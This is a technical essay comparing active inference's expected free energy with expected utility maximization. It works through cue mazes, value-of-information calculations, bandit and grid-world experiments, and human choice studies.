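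The scoring rule does not reproduce the preference for the coin toss. An agent that sees the coin land can report the result with certainty and scores zero, but it also scores zero if it takes the first outcome without tossing. The toss creates the uncertainty that it then removes, and only $G$ includes a reward for removing it. Curiosity about existing facts is therefore compatible with a fixed utility function, provided the outcomes include the final report, but a preference for making the future less predictable is not.

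### Two accounts of what an agent is

Whether that taste counts as a defect depends on what one expects from a theory of agency. Expected utility theory starts from conditions on consistent choice and leaves the agent's goals open. If an agent violates those conditions, its choices are usually considered faulty. Active inference starts from how organisms persist and represent their world. On that approach, a conflict with the independence axiom might be a fact about organisms, but that claim would need empirical support.

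*Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* goes furthest towards treating variety as fundamental. It groups active inference with empowerment, which values a varied and reliable influence on future observations, and with the maximum occupancy principle. An agent following the maximum occupancy principle has no goals in the ordinary sense. It tries to follow as many different paths of states and actions as possible, and values food, for instance, because dying would end the exploration. This reverses the usual assumption that curiosity evolved because it helps animals obtain rewards. From this perspective, the preference distribution $C$ limits where the agent explores, and we would expect the agent to prefer coin tosses.

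According to Gottwald and Braun, active inference differs from utility theory with limits on information processing in the kind of explanation it offers. The utility theory describes what behaviour achieves under ideal conditions and includes little about the mechanism behind it. Active inference often combines a claim about what the organism optimizes with a claim about how its brain does the calculation. Evidence that neurons pass messages as the theory describes would support the second claim but would not show that people should prefer a 90% chance of success to a certain one.

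Kuhn thinks expected utility cannot compete with active inference on first principles, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute which objective those principles imply. Kuhn also explains why the answer should matter to economists. Welfare economics, which informs public policy, adds up people's interests on the assumption that they maximize expected utility. If people minimized $G$ instead, an economist who inferred their utilities from their choices could conclude that they liked the prizes when they actually liked the unpredictability.

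## Does an expected utility maximizer need a separate reward for information?

The usual example of the information term in $G$ is a maze where a cue reveals which arm holds a reward. An agent maximizing expected utility has a reason to visit the cue unless it plans as though it would learn nothing along the way, although proponents of active inference say it has no such reason.

### The cue maze

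In the version that Sajid and colleagues simulated, a mouse starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze and has two moves. Either the left or the right arm contains cheese, and the mouse considers both equally likely. A black or white cue in the lower arm shows which arm has the cheese. Once the mouse enters the left or right arm, it cannot leave. Finding cheese has a log preference of 6 before normalization, finding none has −6, and every other outcome has 0. The correct arm delivers the cheese 98% of the time.

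Three agents played 50 trials each. The agent that minimized $G$ went to the cue and then to the cheese every time. The agent that maximized information gain also went to the cue, but then stayed there or returned to the centre. The agent that maximized expected utility began each trial by staying at the centre or visiting the cue, with equal probability. It went on to the correct arm if it had seen the cue, and otherwise its second move was arbitrary. According to the paper, this agent "does not care about the information inferred", and maximizing expected utility leads to suboptimal behaviour.

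The simulated agent chose among ten fixed plans. A plan such as "cue, then left" finds the cheese half the time, so its expected log preference is zero, as it is for the other nine. Four plans begin by staying at the centre, four begin with the cue, one begins with the left arm and one with the right. If the program adds the probabilities of plans that share a first move, as the standard scheme does, staying and visiting the cue each get 0.4. That would explain why the agent divided its first moves between these two and never went straight to an arm.

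Kuhn replies that an expected utility maximizer should compare the lotteries that its strategies lead to. If the cheese is worth 1 and the wrong arm −1, gambling on an arm is worth

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$$

while reading the cue and then choosing an arm is worth 1. The agent therefore reads the cue, even though its utility function is linear and gives no credit for information.

This reply assumes closed-loop planning, as in the three-armed game. With the preferences in the simulation, the policy of reading the cue and following it is worth $0.98 \times 6 - 0.02 \times 6 = 5.76$, while every fixed plan is worth zero. The simulation therefore shows what an open-loop planner does, but Sajid and colleagues attribute the result to expected utility. Their agent used the cue whenever it happened to see it, so it had the beliefs and preferences it needed, but it chose its first move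 without anticipating that it would use the cue.

The agent that minimized $G$ also scored fixed plans, so it did not anticipate this either. It visited the cue because the $\ln 2$ nats (about 0.69) of information broke the tie.

A small penalty for visiting the cue is enough to make the two agents act differently. If each visit lowers log preference by 0.8, beginning at the cue scores 0.11 worse than beginning at the centre, whatever the second move is. The active inference agent will then gamble on an arm, either immediately or after waiting at the centre, depending on how it turns the plans' scores into an action, and on average it gains nothing. A closed-loop expected utility maximizer would still visit the cue, and would accept any penalty up to 5.76 to do so.

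The cue is also not always worth visiting. The simulated mice could not learn from one trial to the next, but the cheese was in the same arm in 46 of the 50 trials. The paper kept a separate performance score, which the agents did not use. It gave 5 for finding the cheese after reading the cue, 10 for going straight to it, and −10 for the wrong arm. Ignoring the 2% failures, always reading the cue would score 250 and always going straight to the usual arm would score 420. By this score, the cue is not worth visiting once the mouse is more than 75% sure where the cheese is.

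### When the agent can leave the arms

In the \$1,000 maze of Da Costa and colleagues, the agent can leave the arms, and it gains or loses \$1,000 for each step it spends in one. It again has two moves. Reading the cue first guarantees \$1,000. Trying an arm first yields \$2,000 or nothing, with equal probability, because an agent that enters the wrong arm can move to the right one and recover its loss. (The paper lists \$1,000 as a third possible payoff of trying an arm first, but no sequence of those moves produces it if the agent then collects the reward.)

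According to the paper, a reward maximizer expects zero reward in all four locations and picks one at random. A quarter of the time it stays in the middle, learns nothing and has to guess. Its average payoff is \$750. However, this agent plans only one step ahead. With two-step closed-loop planning, it would value the cue and each top arm at \$1,000 and staying in the middle at zero, so it would never stay.

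The agent would still be indifferent between the cue and the arms only if it valued money linearly, which economists call being risk-neutral. Kuhn sets the agent's utility to the total payoff, in thousands of dollars, raised to the power $c$. Reading the cue then has an expected utility of $1^c = 1$, and trying an arm has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 2^c$. With $c = 1$, both equal 1, so the agent is indifferent. With $c = 0.5$, the arm's expected utility is 0.71, so the agent reads the cue. With $c = 2$, it is 2, so the agent gambles.

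Choosing the cue in this maze therefore shows risk aversion and is little evidence of curiosity. The cue and the arms both reveal the reward's location before the second move, so a bonus for information cannot favor one over the other. Da Costa and colleagues include an agent that maximizes reward plus information gain. It avoids the middle but has no preference among the other three locations. If reward is log preference, this agent's objective is the usual form of $G$, with a pragmatic term and an epistemic term.

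Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller can produce the desired behaviour by adjusting the rewards. If the middle costs \$1 and the bad arm costs \$1,001, the reward maximizer goes to the cue. But they object that nothing determines whether the loss should be \$1,001 or \$1,005, and that adjusted rewards can have unexpected effects in complex environments.

A closed-loop planner does not need the penalty for staying in the middle, because it already accounts for the wasted move. It does need some aversion to losses, but Kuhn points out that economists have long studied concave utility functions and do not regard them as ad hoc bonuses. The objection about arbitrary numbers also applies to active inference, where the modeller must choose the preference distribution $C$ and its inverse temperature.

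### What information is worth

In 1966, the decision theorist Ronald Howard defined the value of information in terms of what a decision-maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved, for example by a clairvoyant. Wei uses the extension of this definition to imperfect observations:

$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_{P(o)}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a,o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a]$$

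In the first term, the agent takes the best action after seeing the observation, while in the second it has to choose without seeing it. The result is in units of utility.

The commuter from the beginning has utilities of 1 for catching the bus, 0.6 for walking and 0 for being stranded. Before the commuter saw the stop, waiting had an expected utility of 0.8. A phone that shows exactly where the bus is would let the commuter wait if it is coming and walk if it has gone. This raises the expected utility to $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.92$, so the phone's information is worth 0.12.

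The stop is a weaker clue. It is empty 20% of the time, and the commuter then walks. When it isn't empty, the probability that the bus is still coming rises to 0.9, and the commuter waits. The expected utility with looking is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.84$, so the value of looking is 0.04.

The commuter could also ask a passer-by whose guesses about the bus are right 65% of the time, or find out whether the next bus will be red or green, with each color equally likely.

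| Observation | Information gain, in nats | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Bus's position on the phone | 0.500 | 0.12 |
| Whether people are at the stop | 0.106 | 0.04 |
| The passer-by's guess | 0.030 | 0 |
| Colour of the next bus | 0.693 | 0 |

The passer-by's guess is relevant but has no value. If the passer-by thinks the bus has gone, the probability that it is still coming falls only to 0.68, and waiting remains better than walking. Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, state the general rule that information has no value if the decision-maker would make the same decision whatever the information turned out to be. The value of information cannot be negative, since the agent can ignore what it sees, and it cannot exceed the value of perfect information.

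The colour of the bus offers the most information of the four and is useless to a commuter who only wants to get home. All 0.693 nats still count in its favour in $G$, as long as the commuter's model includes colour as a hidden state. A commuter who had time to look up only one thing and chose it by minimizing $G$ for that step would look up the colour. The modeller could prevent this by leaving colour out of the model, but would then have to decide in advance what is relevant. Expected utility maximization doesn't require that decision, because irrelevant facts get a value of zero in the calculation.

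Information gain limits how valuable an observation can be. Wei proves that, for a single decision, the value of information is at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{2I}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $I$ is the expected information gain. An observation with no information gain therefore has no value. But the value can be well below the limit. For the phone, the limit is 1.00 and the actual value is 0.12. An observation can even provide information and have no value. The bus's colour has a limit of 1.18 and an actual value of zero.

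### The bonus as a substitute for looking ahead

In the cue maze, the information bonus makes an open-loop planner do what a closed-loop planner does without it. Wei argues that this holds more generally, and that the bonus makes up for what the standard scheme misses by planning in open loop.

The argument starts with a limit on how much there is to miss. Let $V_{\text{open}}(b)$ be the highest total reward the agent can expect from belief $b$ if it plans as though it will see nothing more. Let $\bar b$ be its forecast of the next state and $b_o$ its belief after it also sees the next observation. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, then

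$$0 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{open}}(b_o)\big] - V_{\text{open}}(\bar b) \;\le\; \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2I}$$

The middle expression is the agent's average gain from being able to take the next observation into account. It cannot be negative because the agent could follow the same plan whatever it saw. The upper bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far an observation carrying $I$ nats can shift the agent's probabilities on average, and a small shift can change the expected reward only a little.

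In Kuhn's version of the maze, only one decision remains after the cue, so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ drops out and the limit is $\sqrt{2\ln 2}$, or about 1.18. The actual gain is 1, which is fairly close to the limit.

For an agent that acts forever, this leads to Wei's limits on the loss relative to the Bayes-optimal policy. The earlier comparison gave only their rates. In full, they are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{loss, reward only} &\le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(k+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar I\\ \text{loss, with bonus} &\le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(k+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar I - \frac{k+1}{1-\gamma}\,\bar I\end{aligned}$$

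Here $\bar I$ is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy, and $\varepsilon$ measures how poorly the reward-only agent rates that policy's actions. The constant $k$ is the largest ratio, across agents, beliefs and actions, of how often an agent takes an action while holding a belief to how often the Bayes-optimal policy does.

The proof calculates the benefit of the bonus, the last term in the second line, by subtracting the bonus from the most that the information could be worth. If the information is actually worth nothing, the reward-only agent has missed nothing, and adding the bonus would only distort its choices.

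For example, suppose an agent can either work or watch a screen at every step. Working earns a reward of 1 and shows a new random number from 1 to 8. The screen earns nothing and shows a new random number from 1 to 100. The numbers have no use, but the agent's model includes them as hidden states. An agent that maximizes reward always works. An agent with the bonus scores working at $1 + \ln 8 = 3.08$ and watching at $\ln 100 = 4.61$, so it watches the screen forever and earns nothing.

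This does not contradict the theorem, because Wei assumes that the agent with the bonus rates the Bayes-optimal policy's actions at least as highly, on average, as the reward-only agent does. Wei considers this reasonable because the bonus encourages the agent to seek information, as a Bayes-optimal agent would. But Wei is then assuming much of what the theorem is supposed to establish, which is that seeking more information brings an agent closer to the Bayes-optimal policy.

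The constant $k$ causes a more serious problem. If an agent ever takes an action that the Bayes-optimal policy would never take with the same belief, the ratio is infinite and the theorem sets no limit on the loss. Otherwise, the agent takes only optimal actions and its loss is zero. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for an agent that loses reward. Comparing the agents with a policy that sometimes takes suboptimal actions could make $k$ finite, but that policy would not be Bayes-optimal.

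The limits are also very loose. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. No agent can then lose more than 20 in total. Even with the smallest possible $k$, which is 1, and the 2 nats per step that the proof requires, the limits are at least 360 without the bonus and 320 with it. Both are far above 20, so they don't show which agent loses more.

The requirement of 2 nats arises because the proof replaces $\sqrt{2I}$ with $I$ to subtract the bonus directly, which is valid only if $I$ is at least 2. The cue provides 0.69 nats, for which $\sqrt{2I}$ is 1.18, so this step fails in the maze that best illustrates the idea. As the information gain approaches zero, the bonus shrinks much faster than the upper bound on the information's value. Kandemir and Çelikok's bonus avoids this mismatch because it uses the square root of the information gain.

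An agent cannot keep gaining 2 nats per step about a fixed hidden state. If the state has $n$ possible values, all the agent's observations together can provide at most $\ln n$ nats about it. For a million possible values, the limit is 13.8 nats, enough for six such steps, but the theorem requires such steps to continue indefinitely. They can do so only if the world keeps changing unpredictably.

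In many real problems, uncertainty disappears after a few steps, so Wei expects the differences between the agents to become very small. The cue maze is an exception. A single observation removes all uncertainty about where the cheese is, but the difference can still be large because an agent that doesn't anticipate using that observation can miss all the reward available.

A bonus can still correct an open-loop planner that undervalues information, but the size of the bonus has little to do with how much the planner undervalues it. The cue in the simulated maze and the colour of the bus both get a bonus of 0.69 nats, although the cue is worth 5.76 and the colour is worth nothing.

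### Counting information twice

Sophisticated inference plans in closed loop, so its expected reward already includes the cheese that the cue will help it find, and it has no such error to correct. It still adds the information gain, so it counts useful information twice, once for the reward it will bring and once for the nats it contains.

Kuhn's payoffs show the effect. Suppose log preference equals utility, and count the information about the cheese's location only once over the two moves.

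| Agent | Utility it expects after the cue | Information bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop expected utility | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Standard active inference | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sophisticated inference | 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 |

Reading the cue is worth 1 because it raises the expected utility from 0 to 1. The standard scheme undervalues it and sophisticated inference overvalues it. If someone offers the mouse a guaranteed prize worth 0.8 to skip the maze, the mouse refuses if it maximizes expected utility or uses sophisticated inference, but accepts if it uses the standard scheme. If the prize is worth 1.5, a mouse that maximizes expected utility accepts it, while one that uses sophisticated inference refuses it and reads the cue.

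Changing the inverse temperature $\beta$ affects the two schemes in opposite ways. Under sophisticated inference, the agent accepts the prize of 1.5 once $\beta$ exceeds 1.39, because the extra reward then outweighs the bonus. Under the standard scheme, the agent refuses the prize of 0.8 only if $\beta$ is below 0.87, because it values the cue only for the bonus.

One can defend the extra term by treating information as a goal in its own right. Wei suggests that "Bayes optimal" in active inference may refer to the best experiment as well as the most rewarding action. Information would then be worth having for its own sake, as well as for the reward it helps the agent get. But how much reward the agent should give up for information is another question about preferences. We cannot use the cue maze to settle this, because an agent that wants only the cheese already has reason to read the cue.

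The other reason to use a bonus is that exact closed-loop planning often takes too much computation, and some faster methods miss the value of information entirely. One common approximation, QMDP, assumes that the agent will see the state perfectly after its next move. In the maze, a QMDP agent expects to know where the cheese is whether or not it visits the cue, so it would not give up even a little reward to go there. Open-loop planning also misses the cue's value, because it assumes that the agent will never learn where the cheese is.

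Wei describes one proposed remedy, a method from 1996. When the agent is uncertain, it chooses the action that should leave it least uncertain, and otherwise it pursues reward. A 2020 method by Genevieve Flaspohler and colleagues instead estimates the value of information and plans in open loop only where that value is low. This saves computation without rewarding the agent for information it will not use.

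## What do experiments comparing the two objectives show?

Expected free energy had its largest advantage in three grid worlds that Nuijten and colleagues simulated in 2026. In each, the agent does not know the layout but can take an action that reveals something about it.

- Frozen Lake: the agent crosses a 4×4 grid with two hidden holes to reach the opposite corner, on ice that makes it slip 10% of the time. It gets noisy readings of where the holes are, and one scan makes all later readings almost exact.
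- RockSample: three rocks are each good or bad with equal probability. Sampling a good rock earns 2, sampling a bad one costs 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. The agent can check a rock from a distance, and the reading is more reliable the closer it is.
- Wumpus World: the agent looks for gold among four pits and a monster, using noisy signals that a hazard is nearby. A scan sharpens the signals for one step.

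Each method played 1,000 episodes of each world.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Cross-entropy planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimizing planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Older heuristic without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full $G$-based planning | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

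Cross-entropy planning, the version that maximizes expected reward, did little better than marginal inference, so treating the agent's actions as choices made little difference here.

Risk-minimizing planning also rewards unpredictable moves, which do not occur in RockSample. In Wumpus World, this extra term raised success from 5.5% to 24.0%, which the paper attributes to random slips. This result is hard to interpret because the agent slips only 1% of the time there, and the same term gave no gain on Frozen Lake, where the agent slips ten times as often. The algorithm was also unstable, converging in at most 40% of runs at any setting in a separate test on Wumpus World.

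The older heuristic rewards clear observations but not novelty, which here means information about the layout. Rewarding clarity is enough on Frozen Lake, where a scan makes every later observation clearer. A check in RockSample or a scan in Wumpus World improves only one reading, and is useful because of what that reading reveals about the layout. Only full $G$-based planning rewards that information, and it was the only method that checked any rocks.

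### What a closed-loop planner would earn

All the planners in these experiments held their beliefs about the layout fixed while looking ahead and updated them only when real observations arrived. Cross-entropy planning could plan a response to where a slip might take it, but not to what it might learn about the layout, so it was not a closed-loop utility maximizer. In RockSample, an unchecked rock has an expected value of $0.5\times2-0.5\times3=-0.5$, so a planner that doesn't account for future learning goes straight to the exit for a reward of 1.

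RockSample is a standard test for POMDP solvers, which plan in closed loop to maximize expected reward and so need no bonus to see the point of checking a rock. A check made on the rock's own square is always correct, so the agent can sample the good rocks and leave the bad ones. With three rocks, its expected reward is

$$1 + 3\times\tfrac12\times2 = 4$$

Less reliable checks can also be worth making. At a distance of 2, a check is correct 75% of the time. After a "good" reading, sampling is worth $0.75\times2-0.25\times3=0.75$, and after a "bad" one the agent can leave without sampling, so the check is worth 0.375.

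No agent can average more than 4 in the long run, so the $G$-based planner's average of 4.01 (95% confidence interval 3.90 to 4.12) matches what a closed-loop reward maximizer would earn. The gap between 4.01 and 1.00 comes from planning without expecting to learn.

The same reasoning applies to any task scored by reward. By definition, the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward given the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs are accurate, no other agent can beat it on average, whatever its objective. So when an agent that minimizes $G$ earns much more reward than a reward-maximizing agent, the reward-maximizing agent must be far from Bayes-optimal.

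On Frozen Lake, the goal is six moves away and the agent has 15 steps, so a closed-loop planner would also have good reason to use one to scan. Slips and noisy signals prevent a simple calculation of the best possible score there or in Wumpus World, so we can't say how far the scores of 95.9% and 40.7% are from the best possible.

### Two mazes and a locked door

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* reports three more experiments with similar planners. In a T-maze with a cue, all the methods that minimize $G$ found the reward in all 200 episodes. The planners without information terms never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time. As in the grid worlds, the expected-reward planner did not plan in closed loop over its beliefs.

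The second experiment used the Reactivity Maze, where the agent has to respond to a random move after reading the cue.

| Method | Reached the goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| $G$-based planning with epistemic priors | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated inference | 94% | 0.96 |
| Standard active inference | 61% | 0.56 |
| Marginal inference | 0% | 0.33 |
| Expected-reward planning | 17% | 0.18 |

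The first planner earned the highest possible reward, 1, every time, so an exact closed-loop reward maximizer would earn it too. Even measured by reward, the expected-reward planner did poorly. It averaged only 0.18, while marginal inference took a guaranteed 0.33 from the safe state in every episode.

The standard scheme's 61% is also far above the 12% that *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* found for the same scheme in its version of this maze, so changing the implementation can evidently affect results as much as changing the objective.

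In the third experiment, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, seeing only the 3×3 area around it. Planning with $G$ and planning for expected reward both succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes, while marginal inference succeeded in 4%. The expected-reward planner was faster, averaging 27.3 steps against 30.7. The agent discovered the key and the door by moving around, so it had no separate information-gathering action to undervalue.

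### Bandits

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, called arms, whose payoff rates it has to learn. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) compared active inference with two established methods. Bayesian UCB takes a high percentile of the agent's belief about each arm's payoff rate as an optimistic estimate, and chooses the arm with the highest estimate. Optimistic Thompson sampling draws a random payoff rate for each arm from that belief, raises any draw below the arm's expected rate to the expected rate, and chooses the arm with the highest result. All three agents learned in the same way and differed only in how they chose arms.

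There were between 10 and 80 arms. One paid off with a probability of 0.55, 0.6 or 0.7, and the rest with a probability of 0.5. The active inference agent chose the arm with the highest value of

$$2\lambda\mu + \frac{1}{2\nu}$$

where $\mu$ is the arm's estimated payoff rate and $\nu$ counts the observations behind the estimate. The first term is the preference for reward, so $2\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$. The second approximates the information gain.

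When the payoff rates never changed, active inference did better at first and worse later. With ten arms, its lead lasted about 10,000 choices. By then some of the 1,000 simulated agents had settled on the wrong arm, and their losses kept growing.

Kandemir and Çelikok's analysis of constant exchange rates between information and reward explains why this can happen. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value used in the comparison, a familiar arm that gives a reward half the time scores about 0.10. An arm with a true reward rate of 60% has about a 2% chance of giving a reward on less than 45% of its first 50 tries. Its score is then below $0.2\times0.45+0.01=0.10$, so the agent switches to the familiar arm and may never return. Marković and colleagues tried reducing $\lambda$ over time and letting the agent learn it, but neither solved the problem.

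Active inference did better when the best arm changed, on average, every 25 to 200 choices. It lost less reward than the other two algorithms in every condition where the best arm's advantage stayed the same after each change. When each change instead gave every arm a new random payoff rate, active inference led by the most on the harder problems. On the easiest problem, Bayesian UCB beat the approximate version of active inference described above and tied with an agent that computed $G$ exactly.

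This is better evidence for $G$ than the grid worlds provide, because both rival algorithms explore deliberately. But the researchers chose $\lambda$ by inspecting results on these same kinds of problem, and used 0.1 for fixed payoffs and 0.5 for changing ones. Bayesian UCB also used a percentile that rises with every choice, reaching 99.98% by the 5,000th. A rising percentile suits fixed payoffs better than changing ones, because old evidence goes out of date when payoffs change.

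Neither rival is a closed-loop utility maximizer. In a bandit problem, a choice affects what the agent will know later, and a Bayes-optimal agent takes that into account. Marković and colleagues say that bandits require no planning, but their reason is only that a choice does not affect which rewards are available later. For independent arms with fixed payoff rates and discounted rewards, the Gittins index gives the Bayes-optimal choice. The experiment shows that $G$ can perform comparably to good shortcuts for calculating this index, and its approximate rule was among the fastest to run.

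### When the agents have different models

An active inference agent can also outperform other agents because it has a better model of the world. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, used a 3×3 version of Frozen Lake in which the goal and a hole occupied two known squares, but the agent did not know which was which. They compared active inference with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error, and with a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent.

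| Agent | Score, goal fixed | Score, goal and hole swap five times |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.79 | 66.08 |

Each score is the average over 500 episodes, where reaching the goal scores 100 and failing scores 0. A score of 98.90 therefore means about 5.5 failures, which is what we would expect from an agent that guesses in the first episode, fails once after each of the five swaps, and otherwise always succeeds.

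The active inference agent recovered so quickly because its model included a hidden variable for which square held the goal, so it could infer from one fall into the hole that the squares had swapped. The Bayesian agent instead kept a running count of where it had found rewards, and after hundreds of episodes it needed many new observations to outweigh the old ones. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian agent with such a variable might do as well.

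The information term cannot explain the difference, because both squares offer the same information gain. An agent that finds the hole learns where the goal is just as surely as if it had found the goal. An expected utility maximizer with the active inference agent's model would have had the same reason to switch squares after a fall.

The Bayesian agent sampled 50 possible worlds, solved each as if it knew that world was the real one, and averaged the results, so it was not a closed-loop planner over beliefs either. This was enough when the goal was fixed. When the researchers translated the same rewards into preferences, 100 for the goal and −100 for the hole, the Bayesian agent scored 99.77 and the active inference agent 99.52, and both took about three moves.

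*Deconstructing deep active inference* reports an experiment that comes closer to changing only the objective. Neural-network agents were trained to control a simple shape in an image. Two agents had the same architecture and differed only in whether their objective included an epistemic term. The agent that maximized reward solved the task, while the agent that minimized $G$ learned to press "down" repeatedly.

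However, the epistemic term in this experiment favoured a small divergence between the agent's prediction and its later belief, whereas true information gain favours a large one. By repeating one action, the agent became very good at predicting its result, which kept the divergence low. The experiment gives reason for caution about approximating $G$ with neural networks, but it doesn't show that information gain itself leads agents to repeat one action. The reward maximizer was a network that had learned which actions led to reward, not a closed-loop planner over beliefs.

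### Do people minimize expected free energy?

To test which objective describes people, researchers need human choices on which the theories disagree, rather than simulations scored by reward. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) asked 20 people who had not eaten for at least three and a half hours to choose between lotteries for snacks. Each lottery contained one or more snacks, all equally likely. At the end, each person received a snack from one of their chosen lotteries.

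The outcomes are fully visible, so minimizing $G$ favors lotteries with higher entropy, while maximizing expected utility does not. A lottery over four equally likely snacks has an entropy of $\ln4$, or 1.39 nats, and a guaranteed snack has none. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks.

People tended to choose the lottery with more snacks. A statistical model that included expected utility, the variance of the utilities and entropy explained their choices better than the same model without entropy, even after a penalty for the extra term. The probability that the model with entropy was more common among people was 0.99, or 0.92 when only trials with similar utilities were included. A second analysis, which estimated each person's preferences from their choices, also favoured minimizing the divergence. On trials where the divergence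 model made a clear prediction but expected utility implied indifference or the opposite choice, people chose as the divergence model predicted 75% of the time.

Participants couldn't use what they learned, so the distinction between open-loop and closed-loop planning doesn't matter here, and the comparison was fair to expected utility in that respect. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference for more snacks as keeping one's options open, but chance picked the snack, so participants had no later choice to make. They measured something closer to the kind of preference for a coin toss that violates the independence axiom.

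People may have favoured the larger selection of snacks for its size rather than its entropy, since with equal probabilities the entropy depends only on how many snacks are on the screen. In a control experiment with colours instead of snacks, 19 people each chose a set of one to four colours and then saw a square in one of them. They again tended to favour larger sets. This makes appetite an unlikely cause, but a liking for variety would produce the same result. Utility theory can also account for choices between colours, because it lets people assign utility to any outcome, although the paper suggests that colours fall outside the theory.

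A stricter test would ask a person to choose between a certain snack and a lottery with equal chances of that snack and one they like less. An expected utility maximizer would never prefer the lottery. An agent that minimizes $G$ would choose the lottery whenever its preference distribution makes the preferred snack less than four times as probable as the other. Later work such as *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* cites the original result as support for the theory, but citing a result does not replicate it.

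In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested curiosity by having 25 people collect apples over 120 trials. People chose between a safe path, which always gave 6 apples, and a risky path, which gave between 0 and 12. The risky path was in either a good or a bad state. On some trials people could give up one apple to find out which, and they usually did.

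The payoffs give an expected utility maximizer the same reason to pay. The risky path averages 9.6 apples in its good state and 2.4 in its bad one. Someone who knows these averages, and considers both states equally likely, gets 6 apples without the cue whichever path they take. With the cue, they can take the risky path only when it is good:

$$0.5\times9.6 + 0.5\times6 - 1 = 6.8$$

The cue is worth 1.8 apples and costs 1, so buying it is no evidence of an information bonus.

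Zhang and colleagues found that active inference fitted people's choices better than two basic reinforcement learning models. Their active inference model had adjustable weights on the separate parts of $G$, and neither reinforcement learning model had a parameter for the value of information. The result supports including that value in models of choice, but it does not show that people weigh information and reward as they are weighted in $G$. A closed-loop utility maximizer that was still learning the payoffs would also value information, and the comparison did not separate that explanation from active inference.

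When people did not know the state of the risky path, they chose the two paths about equally often, which fits poorly with the snack experiment. Both paths averaged 6 apples, but the risky one had an entropy of 1.52 nats and the safe one had none. If people valued entropy in the way $G$ implies, they should have favoured the risky path. A dislike of variable payoffs could have offset the appeal of entropy, so the two results don't contradict each other outright.

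Other studies compare active inference with simple learning rules. *Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders* tested eight active inference models against seven based on the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which moves an estimated value part of the way towards each new reward. The two kinds of model differ in how they learn as well as in their objective, so a better fit for either kind cannot show which objective people have.

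### What would a decisive comparison need?

A fair test would change only the objective. Both agents would have the same model of the world and initial beliefs, and both would plan in closed loop. Log preference would equal $\beta$ times the reward. In a small problem, the researchers could compute both policies exactly, so that a failure to converge would not be mistaken for a difference between the objectives.

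The test would also need information of different kinds. RockSample could provide this with one change: alongside the ordinary rocks, add a rock that the agent can check but never sample. Suppose a check is always correct, takes no time and has a price, and that $\beta$ is 2. Counting each piece of information once, the most that each agent would pay is:

| Agent | Check an ordinary rock | Check a rock it cannot sample |
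|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, open loop | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility, closed loop | 1.00 | 0 |
| Standard active inference | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Sophisticated inference | 1.35 | 0.35 |

Existing experiments mostly compare agents like those in the first and third rows. The agents in the second and fourth rows plan the same way and differ only in the information bonus. With a penalty of 0.2 per check, both would check the ordinary rocks, but only sophisticated inference would also check the useless one. With a penalty of 1.2, only sophisticated inference would check an ordinary rock, and it would earn less reward as a result.

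Researchers should fix $\beta$ in advance or report results for a range of values, because the size of the bonus depends on it. At a $\beta$ of 20, the bonus is only 0.035, and the two closed-loop agents would make the same choice at almost any price. A study of human choice could also estimate $\beta$ from one set of decisions and use it to predict how much people would pay for useless information in another.

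A separate experiment could test whether $G$ is a good shortcut when exact closed-loop planning takes too long. It would give a $G$-based planner and an approximate POMDP solver the same computing time and compare their rewards. The $G$-based planner could earn more reward than an approximate solver, though not more than an exact one. The tasks would again need to include useless information, because a bonus for learning looks most effective when everything the agent can learn is useful.
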